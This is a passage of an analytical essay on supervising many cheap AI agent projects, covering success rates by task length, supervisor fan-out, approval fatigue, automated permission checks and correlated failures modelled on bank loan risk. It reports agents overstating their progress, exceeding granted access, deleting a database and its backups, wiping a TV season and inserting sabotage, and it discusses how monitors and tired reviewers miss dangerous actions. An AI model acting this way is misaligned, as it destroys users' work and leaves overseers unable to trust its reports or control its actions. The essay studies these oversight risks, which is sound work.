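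Organisation mattered as much as the choice of model. Cursor ran the same models with an older version of its software, in which agents often edited the same files at once. One run produced more than 70,000 conflicts between edits in less than two hours, and Cursor stopped it. The new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. It gives each design decision to one planner, sends conflicts to a neutral agent and has several reviewers check the work. The reviewers see different information or run on different models, so their mistakes overlap less. Lin suspects this layered review helped a lot to keep the quality up.

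Cursor sells both the software and the cheap model. The result comes from a single task with unusually clear instructions, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public code in training. A firm with vague instructions should expect to spend more on planning, and its cheap workers may build the wrong thing.

### Long tasks and the half-life model

Task length changes the comparison more than almost anything else. METR measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warns that the time horizon isn't how long an agent can work on its own, since agents are usually much faster than people.

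In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. A long task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the attempt. If the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute of human work, an agent has a half-life h, just like a radioactive atom, and completes a task of length t with probability

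2^(−t/h)

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 25% of two-hour tasks, 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The average number of attempts needed for one success grows exponentially with task length, so a low price per attempt can't compensate once tasks are long enough.

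Suppose a weak agent has a half-life of one hour and costs $1 per attempt, while a strong one has a half-life of eight hours and costs $50. For simplicity, each agent's price is the same at every task length. The last two columns use a check that passes 2% of wrong answers.

| Length of task | Cost per success, weak | Cost per success, strong | Accepted answers that are right, weak | Accepted answers that are right, strong |
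|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $4 | $59 | 94% | 99.6% |
| 4 hours | $16 | $71 | 77% | 99% |
| 8 hours | $256 | $100 | 16% | 98% |
| 16 hours | $65,536 | $200 | 0.1% | 94% |

If the weak agent costs c and has a half-life h, and the strong one costs C and has a half-life H, the strong one becomes cheaper per success once the task is longer than

log2(C/c) / (1/h − 1/H)

In the example, that is about six and a half hours. The strong agent can be the better choice well before then because the check is imperfect. At four hours, the weak agent still costs less than a quarter as much as the strong one, but almost a quarter of its accepted answers are wrong.

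If the firm can divide an eight-hour task into eight one-hour pieces and check each one, the weak agent needs about two attempts per piece, or 16 in total, which cost $16 instead of $256. Each accepted piece is right 98% of the time, so the whole task is right about 85% of the time. Splitting helps explain why cheap workers did so well at Cursor, where the planners had already cut the job into small pieces.

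### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant risk. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which can be written as

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the risk of a fatal mistake falls as the task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has survived the start has understood the job. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord, who proposed the half-life model, accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably declines. If it does, agents are better at very long tasks and worse at short ones than the half-life model predicts.

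The short-task prediction fits METR's figures. Under the half-life model, an agent should complete 80% of tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that tasks had to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a κ between 0.63 and 0.82.

With κ at 0.7, the weak agent in the example completes 5% of eight-hour tasks instead of 0.4%, so each success costs about $20 instead of $256. The strong agent doesn't become cheaper until tasks are about 17 hours long.

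But the same curve could have a different cause. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success rates across many tasks can't show whether the risk of failure falls during each task or some tasks are much easier than others. How much retries help depends on which explanation is right. If the weak agent has a 5% chance at every eight-hour task, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of at least one success. If it always completes 5% of the tasks and never completes the rest, it still completes only 5% after 20 attempts at each. The 2024 results on repeated attempts suggest that real tasks lie between these extremes, with large differences in difficulty. The 17-hour figure therefore probably makes the weak agent look better than it is.

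### Choosing an agent for the task

Many cheap attempts work better when tasks are short or divide into short pieces, when software can check the results and rarely passes a bad one, and when the cheap agent succeeds at least occasionally on nearly every task. Software projects with thorough tests often meet these conditions, and a program can check formal proofs perfectly. A stronger agent is worth its price when a task is long and its steps must be done in order, when a person must judge each result, or when accepting a wrong answer costs several times what a right one is worth.

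If a cheap check exists, the firm can often use both agents, trying the weak one first and passing the failures it detects to the strong one. Suppose the $1 agent solves 60% of tasks on its first attempt. With the check that misses 2% of failures, the average cost is about $21 per task, compared with $50 for the strong agent alone, and the weak agent's mistakes go undetected on 0.8% of tasks. The saving shrinks as tasks get harder. If the weak agent solves only 5% of tasks, the firm saves less than $3 per task, and undetected mistakes rise to 1.9%.

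Under Plan B, each project gets one hour of staff time, which is enough to judge 12 results at five minutes each if staff do nothing else. The $200 budget buys about seven average tasks from Fable 5.2, which a person could judge within the hour. The same money buys 1,400 from Muse Ember, but those are useful only if software can reject nearly all of them.

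## How supervision thins as projects multiply

The case for Plan B assumes that one hour of staff time is enough both to supervise a project and to judge its results. Since the early 2000s, researchers who wanted one person to control several robots at once have studied the limits of a supervisor's attention.

### How many agents one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's independence by its neglect time, which is roughly how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops too far. The number of robots that one person can handle, known as the fan-out, is then

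fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Interaction time is how long the person needs to get a robot working properly again. The extra 1 is the robot the person is currently dealing with.

Suppose an agent works for 54 minutes and then needs six minutes of help. Its fan-out is 54/6 + 1, or 10. Under Plan B, a project's $200 buys about 5.5 hours of Fable 5.2, so the agent needs help about six times, which takes 37 minutes. That leaves 23 minutes for setting the goal and judging the result.

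In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) split interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. They expected the first two to grow with the number of robots. If each switch between agents adds three minutes, the fan-out in the example falls to 7 and the interventions take 55 minutes of the hour.

Agents also have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time to the formula:

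fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of six minutes, the fan-out in the example falls again, to 4.6. Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones. The longest delays came from problems the person hadn't noticed, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for problems waiting in a queue. Including the delays cut the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. The smallest cut, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

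Queues matter less for software agents than for drones, because a paused agent uses no fuel or tokens. But an agent that has misunderstood its goal keeps spending its budget until somebody notices. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the firm's 1,000 staff hours provide only 700 hours of good supervision, or 42 minutes per project.

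Other robot research is more optimistic. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the simple fan-out estimate, and that better rules for choosing which robot to help first can raise that limit. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

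Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it finished or got stuck. This method consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robot alone, because they often stepped in early or set short goals for a robot they didn't trust. Coding agents can also run for longer than people leave them alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or got interrupted. METR estimated at the time that the company's leading model could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If a reply takes 30 seconds, 45 seconds of work gives a fan-out of only 2.5. The longest 0.1% of these stretches already exceeded 45 minutes in January 2026, and users have probably lengthened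 them since then.

### Asking for help only when stuck

Firms have long stretched a manager's time by having workers handle routine problems and pass up only the ones they can't solve. This is called management by exception. The economist Luis Garicano published a model of it in 2000, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, later set out in a survey. Each worker faces one problem per unit of time and asks the manager about any that are too hard. A question costs the manager h units of time, even if she doesn't know the answer. If workers pass up a share u of their problems, n workers take up n × h × u of the manager's time. She has one unit to give, so she can serve at most

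1 / (h × u)

workers. If a problem takes an agent an hour and a question takes the manager six minutes, h is 0.1. If agents pass up 10% of their problems, she can serve 100 of them.

A firm is more efficient when workers learn the common problems and managers learn the rare ones. If a manager knew how to solve a common problem and her workers knew how to solve a rare one that was equally hard to learn, the firm could swap the two. The total amount of knowledge would stay the same, but the workers would have fewer questions.

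The model assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem knows that she can't. Suppose that 10% of problems are too hard for each agent, but it recognises only 30% of those. It then passes 3% of its problems to the manager, and the formula implies that one manager can serve 333 agents, instead of the 100 she could serve if they recognised every problem that was too hard. The agents look easier to manage because they miss most of the problems they can't solve, and 7% of their problems end in wrong answers that the manager never hears about.

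To find those errors, the manager has to check the answers that the agent was sure of. If each check takes three minutes, she spends 0.3% of her time per agent on questions and 4.85% on checks, so she can serve only 19 agents.

### How well agents know when they are wrong

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work produced the most realistic estimates. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. A firm could ask for an estimate before it spends anything on a project and give more attention to projects with low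 estimates, but it shouldn't take the percentages literally.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found a similar bias in eight newer models. Their forecasts became more realistic as the work went on, but at the end they still generally overestimated how much they had completed. In one run described by *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent doing AI research wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the standard method's was 3,395. It made its optimistic statements after changing code or launching jobs, without testing whether the changes worked, so a manager who read only its progress messages would not have stepped in.

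Users' complaints are a poor guide to how often agents overrate their own work, because users can report only the mistakes they find. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 237 cases of unwarranted confidence and only 33 in which an agent overrated its own work.

In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. It also asked about vague requests and missing passwords. An agent can easily see such gaps, so a manager can learn little from these questions about whether it would notice a mistake in work it considers finished. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

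### How much attention a project deserves

If a firm can't rely on agents to report their own mistakes, it has to decide how much time to spend looking for them. A simple model with illustrative figures shows what this decision depends on.

Suppose an unsupervised project has a probability p0 of causing harm, and s hours of supervision reduce that to p0 × e^(−ks). The harm costs L, and an hour of attention is worth w in its best other use. The firm wants to minimise

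p0 × e^(−ks) × L + w × s

It should keep adding attention until the last hour prevents only w of expected loss. That gives

s = ln(k × p0 × L / w) / k

If k × p0 × L is less than w, even the first hour isn't worth its cost, and the best s is zero.

Let p0 be 5% and k be 1, so each hour of supervision removes 63% of the remaining risk. If staff time is worth only its hiring cost of $100 an hour, a project that could cause $20,000 of damage warrants 2.3 hours.

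But the firm's hours are fixed, and a busy firm has other uses for them. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a hit is worth $500,000 and that one small project in 500 succeeds. The average project then brings in $1,000. If it costs $200 in agent work and takes one hour of staff time, each hour spent starting another project earns $800. The table compares the two values of w.

| Possible loss | Best supervision if an hour is worth $100 | Best supervision if an hour is worth $800 |
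|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | none | none |
| $5,000 | 55 minutes | none |
| $20,000 | 2.3 hours | 13 minutes |
| $200,000 | 4.6 hours | 2.5 hours |

When the firm has many promising projects to start, an hour of supervision becomes more valuable and each project gets less of it. The smallest loss that warrants any attention rises from $2,000 to $16,000. This is reasonable given the firm's own costs and benefits. Venture investors made a similar choice when they took fewer board seats after start-ups became cheap.

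The model's smooth curve probably makes brief supervision look more useful than it is. If a supervisor needs half an hour to understand a project before she can spot anything wrong with it, the 13 minutes in the table are wasted. The firm would do better to watch some of the $20,000 projects properly and leave others alone, or to start fewer projects.

The value of k also depends on who is supervising. In its June 2026 study of coding sessions, Anthropic rated how well each user understood the task. Novices had a success that the records could confirm in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached a confirmed success 4% of the time and experts 15%. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, though experts may still differ from novices in other ways. If Plan B's projects cover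 dozens of subjects, the firm's two people will be novices in most of them, whereas under Plan A they have time to learn about all ten projects.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

In the model so far, an hour of attention is as useful at the end of the day as at the start, but evidence from coding agents suggests otherwise. Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. A later figure was 97%. High approval rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

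In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports an experiment it ran to find out whether people were reading an agent's permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

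The people caught only six of the 116 commands that the software check missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the software's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who went through 50 requests may also have worked differently from the rest. In the supervision model, a tired reviewer has a low k. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the best amount of supervision for a project with $20,000 at risk falls from 2.3 hours to zero at a wage of $100 an hour, because reviewing no longer prevents enough harm to cover its cost.

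There are good reasons to think the 13.6% is too low for a firm's own staff. The testers weren't working on their own code, and mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It built the automated check, chose the commands, and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. It says that customers who use the check produce about 25% more code submissions. The experiment also didn't measure how many safe commands the testers or the software would have blocked, although in an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the software blocked 0.4%.

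Still, even if real employees were four times as alert as the testers, they would catch 54%, well below the software's 89%. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the software company Cursor, also say that people stop reading carefully after enough requests, though Cursor sells an automated check.

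Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage lasts longer than one tiring session. They apply a 1980s idea called the "irony of automation", which holds that as machines take over more of the work, operators lose the skills they need to step in. They base this argument on earlier studies and don't measure how fast those skills decline. They recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers and making them pause at important points. All three take staff time, which Plan B has already used up.

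### What experienced users do

People who use agents a lot change the way they supervise. In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between two human messages.)

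Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting. The company says good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

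The figures fit both readings. Users who have turned off approvals have to interrupt the agent to stop it, when before they could refuse a command. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat after the change of settings, even if users watched no more closely. Nor does every interruption catch a mistake: in 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

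The best evidence for lighter supervision comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain much of both changes. The figures show that how much help a project needs can fall quickly, so a firm should measure it again with each new model.

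People supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Anthropic used an AI model to classify the actions and couldn't see any later review, so the true share may be higher.

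### Developers with three agents at once

All of this concerns people who may be watching a single agent, but Long and colleagues studied developers who run several. They first interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three agents at once. The most each had tried was generally between three and eight, though one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

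All 14 developers said that coordinating and watching the agents took real effort. Errors and requests for clarification most needed a quick response, but they were also what the developers most reliably missed. One developer couldn't remember their instructions to the first agent after dealing with the second. Another found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same code, sorting out the differences took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

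Better tools help with some of this. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans the work, records each session and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, spent 20 minutes on six small programming jobs with the dashboard and 20 minutes on six similar jobs without it. With the dashboard, they finished an average of 5.7 jobs instead of 4.2 and completed 63% more jobs per minute. The average peak number of agents running at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3. But the developers reported no significant improvement in their sense of control or in how well they could redirect an agent.

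The experiment didn't require anyone to review the code, so the 63% gain applies only to producing work. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40, so a person who wants to read everything can't keep up with even one agent that writes continuously.

Plan B doesn't have to run all 1,000 projects at once. Two people with three agents each could run six projects at a time. If each project takes 5.5 hours to run, they could finish roughly 545 in a quarter of about 500 working hours. To finish 1,000, each person would have to keep between five and six agents running all quarter, which is near the top of what most of these developers had ever tried. The firm could also let agents run overnight, but nobody would be there to answer their questions.

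### When software does the checking

Staff hours may be a poor measure of supervision if people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and software catches 89%. A firm that runs 1,000 projects with a good automated check may be safer than one that runs ten and relies on tired reviewers, because the software applies the same rules to every project. Anthropic reports that somebody in its own offices asked an agent for read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check stopped it.

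The supervision model supports much of this argument. If a check removes 89% of the risk, p0 falls from 5% to 0.55%. With supervision at $100 an hour, the best amount of supervision for a project with $20,000 at risk drops from 2.3 hours to about six minutes, and the combined expected cost of harm and supervision falls from $330 to about $110. In that case, a firm that supervises less is responding sensibly to a safer system.

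But the result is sensitive to how much the check misses. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. At 17%, the best amount of supervision rises from six minutes to 32. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

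In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up some code doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. A firm that spends only a few minutes on each project's instructions will probably write more requests like this, which are harder for the software to classify. Staff time and automated checks are therefore partly complements.

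The check is also designed only to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, not to judge the quality of the work. An agent can build a pricing tool with a wrong formula without taking any action that the check should block. If the firm then uses the tool, it can lose far more than $200. Tests can catch some of these errors, but whoever writes them has to know what the right answer looks like.

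So staff time per project is a poor measure of protection against dangerous commands. It better indicates whether anyone will notice that a project has the wrong goal or result, and Plan B's single hour is often too little to catch those mistakes.

The firm can at least spend each project's hour of staff time where people pay attention. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't show that they catch 39% of bad ones, because some rejections are just changes of mind. Reviewing a plan for all 1,000 projects, at six minutes each, would take 100 hours, a tenth of the firm's staff time. The reviewers would then approve nothing else until an alarm or a random check sent them back to a project.

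## How rare harms add up across many projects

The case for Plan B assumes that a failed project loses only its stake of $200 in agent work and an hour of staff time. Most failures probably do, but a risk that is negligible in one project can be significant across a thousand.

The formula for repeated attempts applies to harm as well as success. If each project independently has a probability q of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one in N projects is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 0.1%, for illustration, Plan A has a 1% chance of at least one serious harm during the quarter, and Plan B has a 63% chance. The average number of harms is 0.01 under Plan A and one under Plan B.

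Gains don't grow as fast as harms. At the break-even success rates in the earlier example, both plans produce two hits on average, but Plan B's expected number of harms is 100 times as large. If the firm can use only its best result, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 raises the expected value of that result about 21.5 times, even with a fat tail of index 1.5 in the value of results, while the expected number of harms rises 100 times. Discarding a result doesn't undo the harm done in producing it. If an agent leaked customer data while writing one of the 998 useless reports, the firm still has to pay for the leak.

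Whether Plan B remains profitable despite these harms depends on how much each one costs. In the earlier example, the average small project earns $800 after agent costs. If each project has a 0.1% risk of causing a harm that costs $50,000, average earnings fall by $50. If the harm costs $800,000, they fall to zero.

### When small projects do less damage

Smaller projects may do less damage when they go wrong. Suppose a harm costs $1 million in a large project and $10,000 in a small one. Both plans then have an expected cost of $10,000 a quarter. Plan B causes harm far more often, but its total cost varies much less, with a standard deviation of about $10,000 compared with $100,000 under Plan A. Plan A has a 1% chance of losing $1 million or more. Plan B would need a hundred harms to lose that much. Its chance of losing more than $50,000 is about 0.06%. If all harms worked like this, a cautious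 firm would prefer Plan B.

Each small project may also be less likely to cause harm, because it is shorter. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, assume that an agent has the same chance of a harmful action at every step, so its risk grows with the number of steps by the same formula. If a small project has a 0.1% risk, a large one with a hundred times as many steps has a 9.5% risk. Both of the firm's plans buy the same amount of agent work, so the chance of at least one harm is 63% under either. Supervision per step is also the same, since both plans use 1,000 staff hours.

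The comparison of 1% with 63% is therefore right only for risks that come with each new project, however short it is. Each project needs its own instructions, which may be vague, and its own permissions, which may be too broad. Each also creates another chance to publish something false or email the wrong people. And when a firm runs a thousand projects, its staff know less about the subject of each one.

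### What an agent can reach

A project's budget limits some losses. An agent with a $200 cap can't waste more than $200 on tokens, and a misleading advertisement with a $50 budget won't mislead many people. Other losses depend on what the agent can access. An agent with the password to a customer database can delete the whole database, whether its job is worth $200 or $20,000.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Nine seconds of agent time costs nine cents at Fable 5.2's average rate. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task at a start-up called PocketOS when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to get into the live database, deleted it, and then deleted the backups. Smith's account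 is a post on a programmers' community site, so the details are less certain than the deletion itself.

The company apparently never meant to give the agent that key, but in another case the access was deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that the show was a Swedish reality competition.

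These cases show how large the damage can be but not how often it happens. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but that count doesn't give a rate without the total number of agent runs.

A firm can reduce the damage a small project could do by limiting the agent's access. If the agent gets a copy of 100 customer records instead of the live database of a million, the largest possible leak falls by a factor of 10,000, and the agent can't delete the originals. But setting these limits takes staff time. At five minutes per project, it would take 83 of Plan B's 1,000 hours.

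### A thousand projects with the same fault

The 63% figure also assumes that projects cause harm independently. But Plan B's projects might all use the same model, tools and instruction template, and a bad update to any of these could affect every project at once. When several projects fail together because they share a cause, this is called correlated failure.

Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring in a given quarter. If it occurs, each of the 1,000 projects has a 10% chance of causing harm, and otherwise none does. The average is still one harmful project per quarter, but the harm is concentrated in the rare quarters when the fault occurs, which average 100 harmful projects each.

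| | Independent risks | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful projects | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1% |
| Typical number when there is any harm | 1 or 2 | about 100 |

Most quarters are safer with the shared fault, and a firm that could absorb any loss would be indifferent, but few firms can. At $10,000 per harm, a hundred harms cost $1 million, five times Plan B's quarterly budget. A firm that repeats Plan B every quarter for ten years has a 33% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

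The shared fault is also harder to discover from experience. If the risks were independent, the firm would almost certainly see a harm within two years and could respond to it. With the shared fault, it has an 82% chance of going five years without a harm, and its record would then look the same as that of a firm with no risk.

Plan A could have the same fault, but it would typically cause harm in only one of the ten projects. Under Plan B, the firm could start its projects in ten batches of 100. If it found the fault before starting the second batch, about ten projects would cause harm instead of a hundred.

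Another remedy is to divide the 100 projects equally between two models. If each model has an independent 1% chance of a fault, the firm has about a 2% chance that 50 projects fail together and a 0.01% chance that all 100 do. The benefit is smaller if the models share faults, and they might, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer.

### How banks model loans that fail together

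Banks have the same problem with loans. Each borrower may be unlikely to default, but a recession can make many of them default together. The standard model gives borrower i a hidden score:

√r × F + √(1 − r) × ε_i

F is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and ε_i is the borrower's own luck. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the bank sets to match the average default rate. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is r. When r is zero, defaults are independent, and when r is one, borrowers with the same threshold all default together or not at all.

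For Plan B, F could stand for the condition of the shared model and tools. Once F is known, each project's chance of causing harm is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(q) − √r × F) / √(1 − r))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses q = 0.1% and gives the expected number of harmful projects among 1,000 for three values of the shared factor.

| Correlation r | Median quarter | Quarter at the worst 1% | Quarter at the worst 0.1% |
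|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 11 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 20 | 100 |

Every row averages one harm per quarter over the long run. As the correlation rises, ordinary quarters have fewer harms and the rare bad quarters have many more. International bank rules use the model to set banks' minimum capital, based on the 99.9% point of the loss distribution, which corresponds to the last column. A bank that based its capital only on ordinary years would hold far too little.

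### The same model applied to AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the monograph gives only their own views. They start from the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money that the bank can't recover and the amount the borrower owes. Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for agents:

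expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the firm can't undo. To undo a harm, the firm has to notice it in time and be able to repair it. If it notices 80% of harms in time and can repair 75% of those, it can undo 60% of harms and can't undo the other 40%. Reach is how many records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can affect. At PocketOS, the access key gave the agent reach, and the loss of the backups made the harm much harder to undo.

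Multiplying the average of each factor gives too low an estimate of expected harm if the factors rise together. An attacker who tricks an agent into a harmful action may also hide the evidence and use the agent's access to get into other systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions in which an agent took up to 12 consequential actions, with an attack in 3% of them. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, or from about 5% to 91% over 12 steps. The share of the harm that the firm could undo fell from 85% to 25%, and reach grew two and a half times. Multiplying the averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

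They then used the common-factor model to compare fleets, with a correlation of 0.55 between sessions. For each fleet, they calculated the reserve per agent that would cover the recoverable financial losses 99% of the time:

| Fleet | Reserve per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on the same model | $782 |

The average loss is $59 per agent. Pooling cuts the reserve by 93% when the agents are independent and by 65% when they all share a model, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they conclude that a fleet on one model earns "essentially no diversification credit". Still, sharing a model raises the reserve for the whole fleet from about $39,000 to about $200,000.

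The part of the risk that comes from the shared fault really doesn't diversify. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a simple case in which a common shock has probability p and costs M per agent, while each agent's independent losses average μ. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst share w of cases. If p is no larger than w, the loss per agent in a very large fleet approaches

M × p/w + μ

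As the firm adds agents, the independent losses average out to μ, but the first term stays the same. In the Plan B example, the shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring and causes 0.1 harms per project. The average number of harms in the worst 5% of quarters is therefore 0.1 × 0.01/0.05 per project, or 20 among 1,000 projects, compared with about 3.5 if the risks were independent. With 10,000 projects, the average would be 200 with the shared fault and only about 17 with independent risks.

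Nagaraj and Lee chose all their parameters for illustration and calibrated none of them to a real deployment, so the dollar figures show how the mechanism works but don't estimate the risk for any actual firm. The floor would exist with other numbers too, as long as some fault can hit the whole fleet at once. The monograph leaves open how common such faults are.

Nagaraj and Lee find that detecting irreversible harm afterwards doesn't lower the floor. To lower it, the firm has to prevent the action or reduce the share of the fleet that is vulnerable to the shared fault. Halving that share helps as much as preventing half of the extra harmful actions. This result assumes that any review comes too late. Claude Code's automated check acts before a command runs, so it would count as prevention unless the fault also disabled it.

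### Harm that spreads from one agent to another

Agents can also pass problems to each other, for example by saving a malicious instruction or a corrupted file in a shared folder. If an affected agent has contact with c others and passes the problem to each with probability t, it affects c × t others on average. When c × t is below one, the problem eventually stops spreading, after reaching an average of 1/(1 − c × t) agents, including the first. With eight contacts and a 10% chance of transmission, that average is five.

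Above one, the outbreak can sweep through the fleet. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak that takes off reaches a share S of a large fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−c × t × S)

With 20 contacts instead of eight, c × t is 2 and S is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to about 5% of the fleet. Plan B's projects have separate goals, so most don't need to share files. Isolating them should therefore be easier than isolating agents that work on one large product.

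Isolation has to cover messages too, since an agent may do something harmful because another agent asked it to, without any technical breach. If technical links give a value of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes off reaches 31% of the fleet. Adding the two assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem by both routes, which Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge may not be true.

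### When spreading a risk makes it worse

The harms in these examples have a fixed size, but real losses vary. When their distribution has a fat enough tail, splitting a risk into smaller pieces increases the danger. *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* (Ibragimov, 2009) shows that the usual advice to diversify is wrong for extremely fat tails but still right for moderately fat ones. The dividing line is a tail index of 1, below which the average loss is infinite.

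The reason is fairly simple. Suppose a firm replaces one project with n independent projects, each of which does 1/n as much damage when the same thing goes wrong. For one small project to cause a disaster of a given size, its mishap has to be n times as severe. With a tail index of a, a mishap that severe is n^(−a) times as likely. But there are now n projects that could have it, so the chance of disaster changes by a factor of about

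n × n^(−a) = n^(1 − a)

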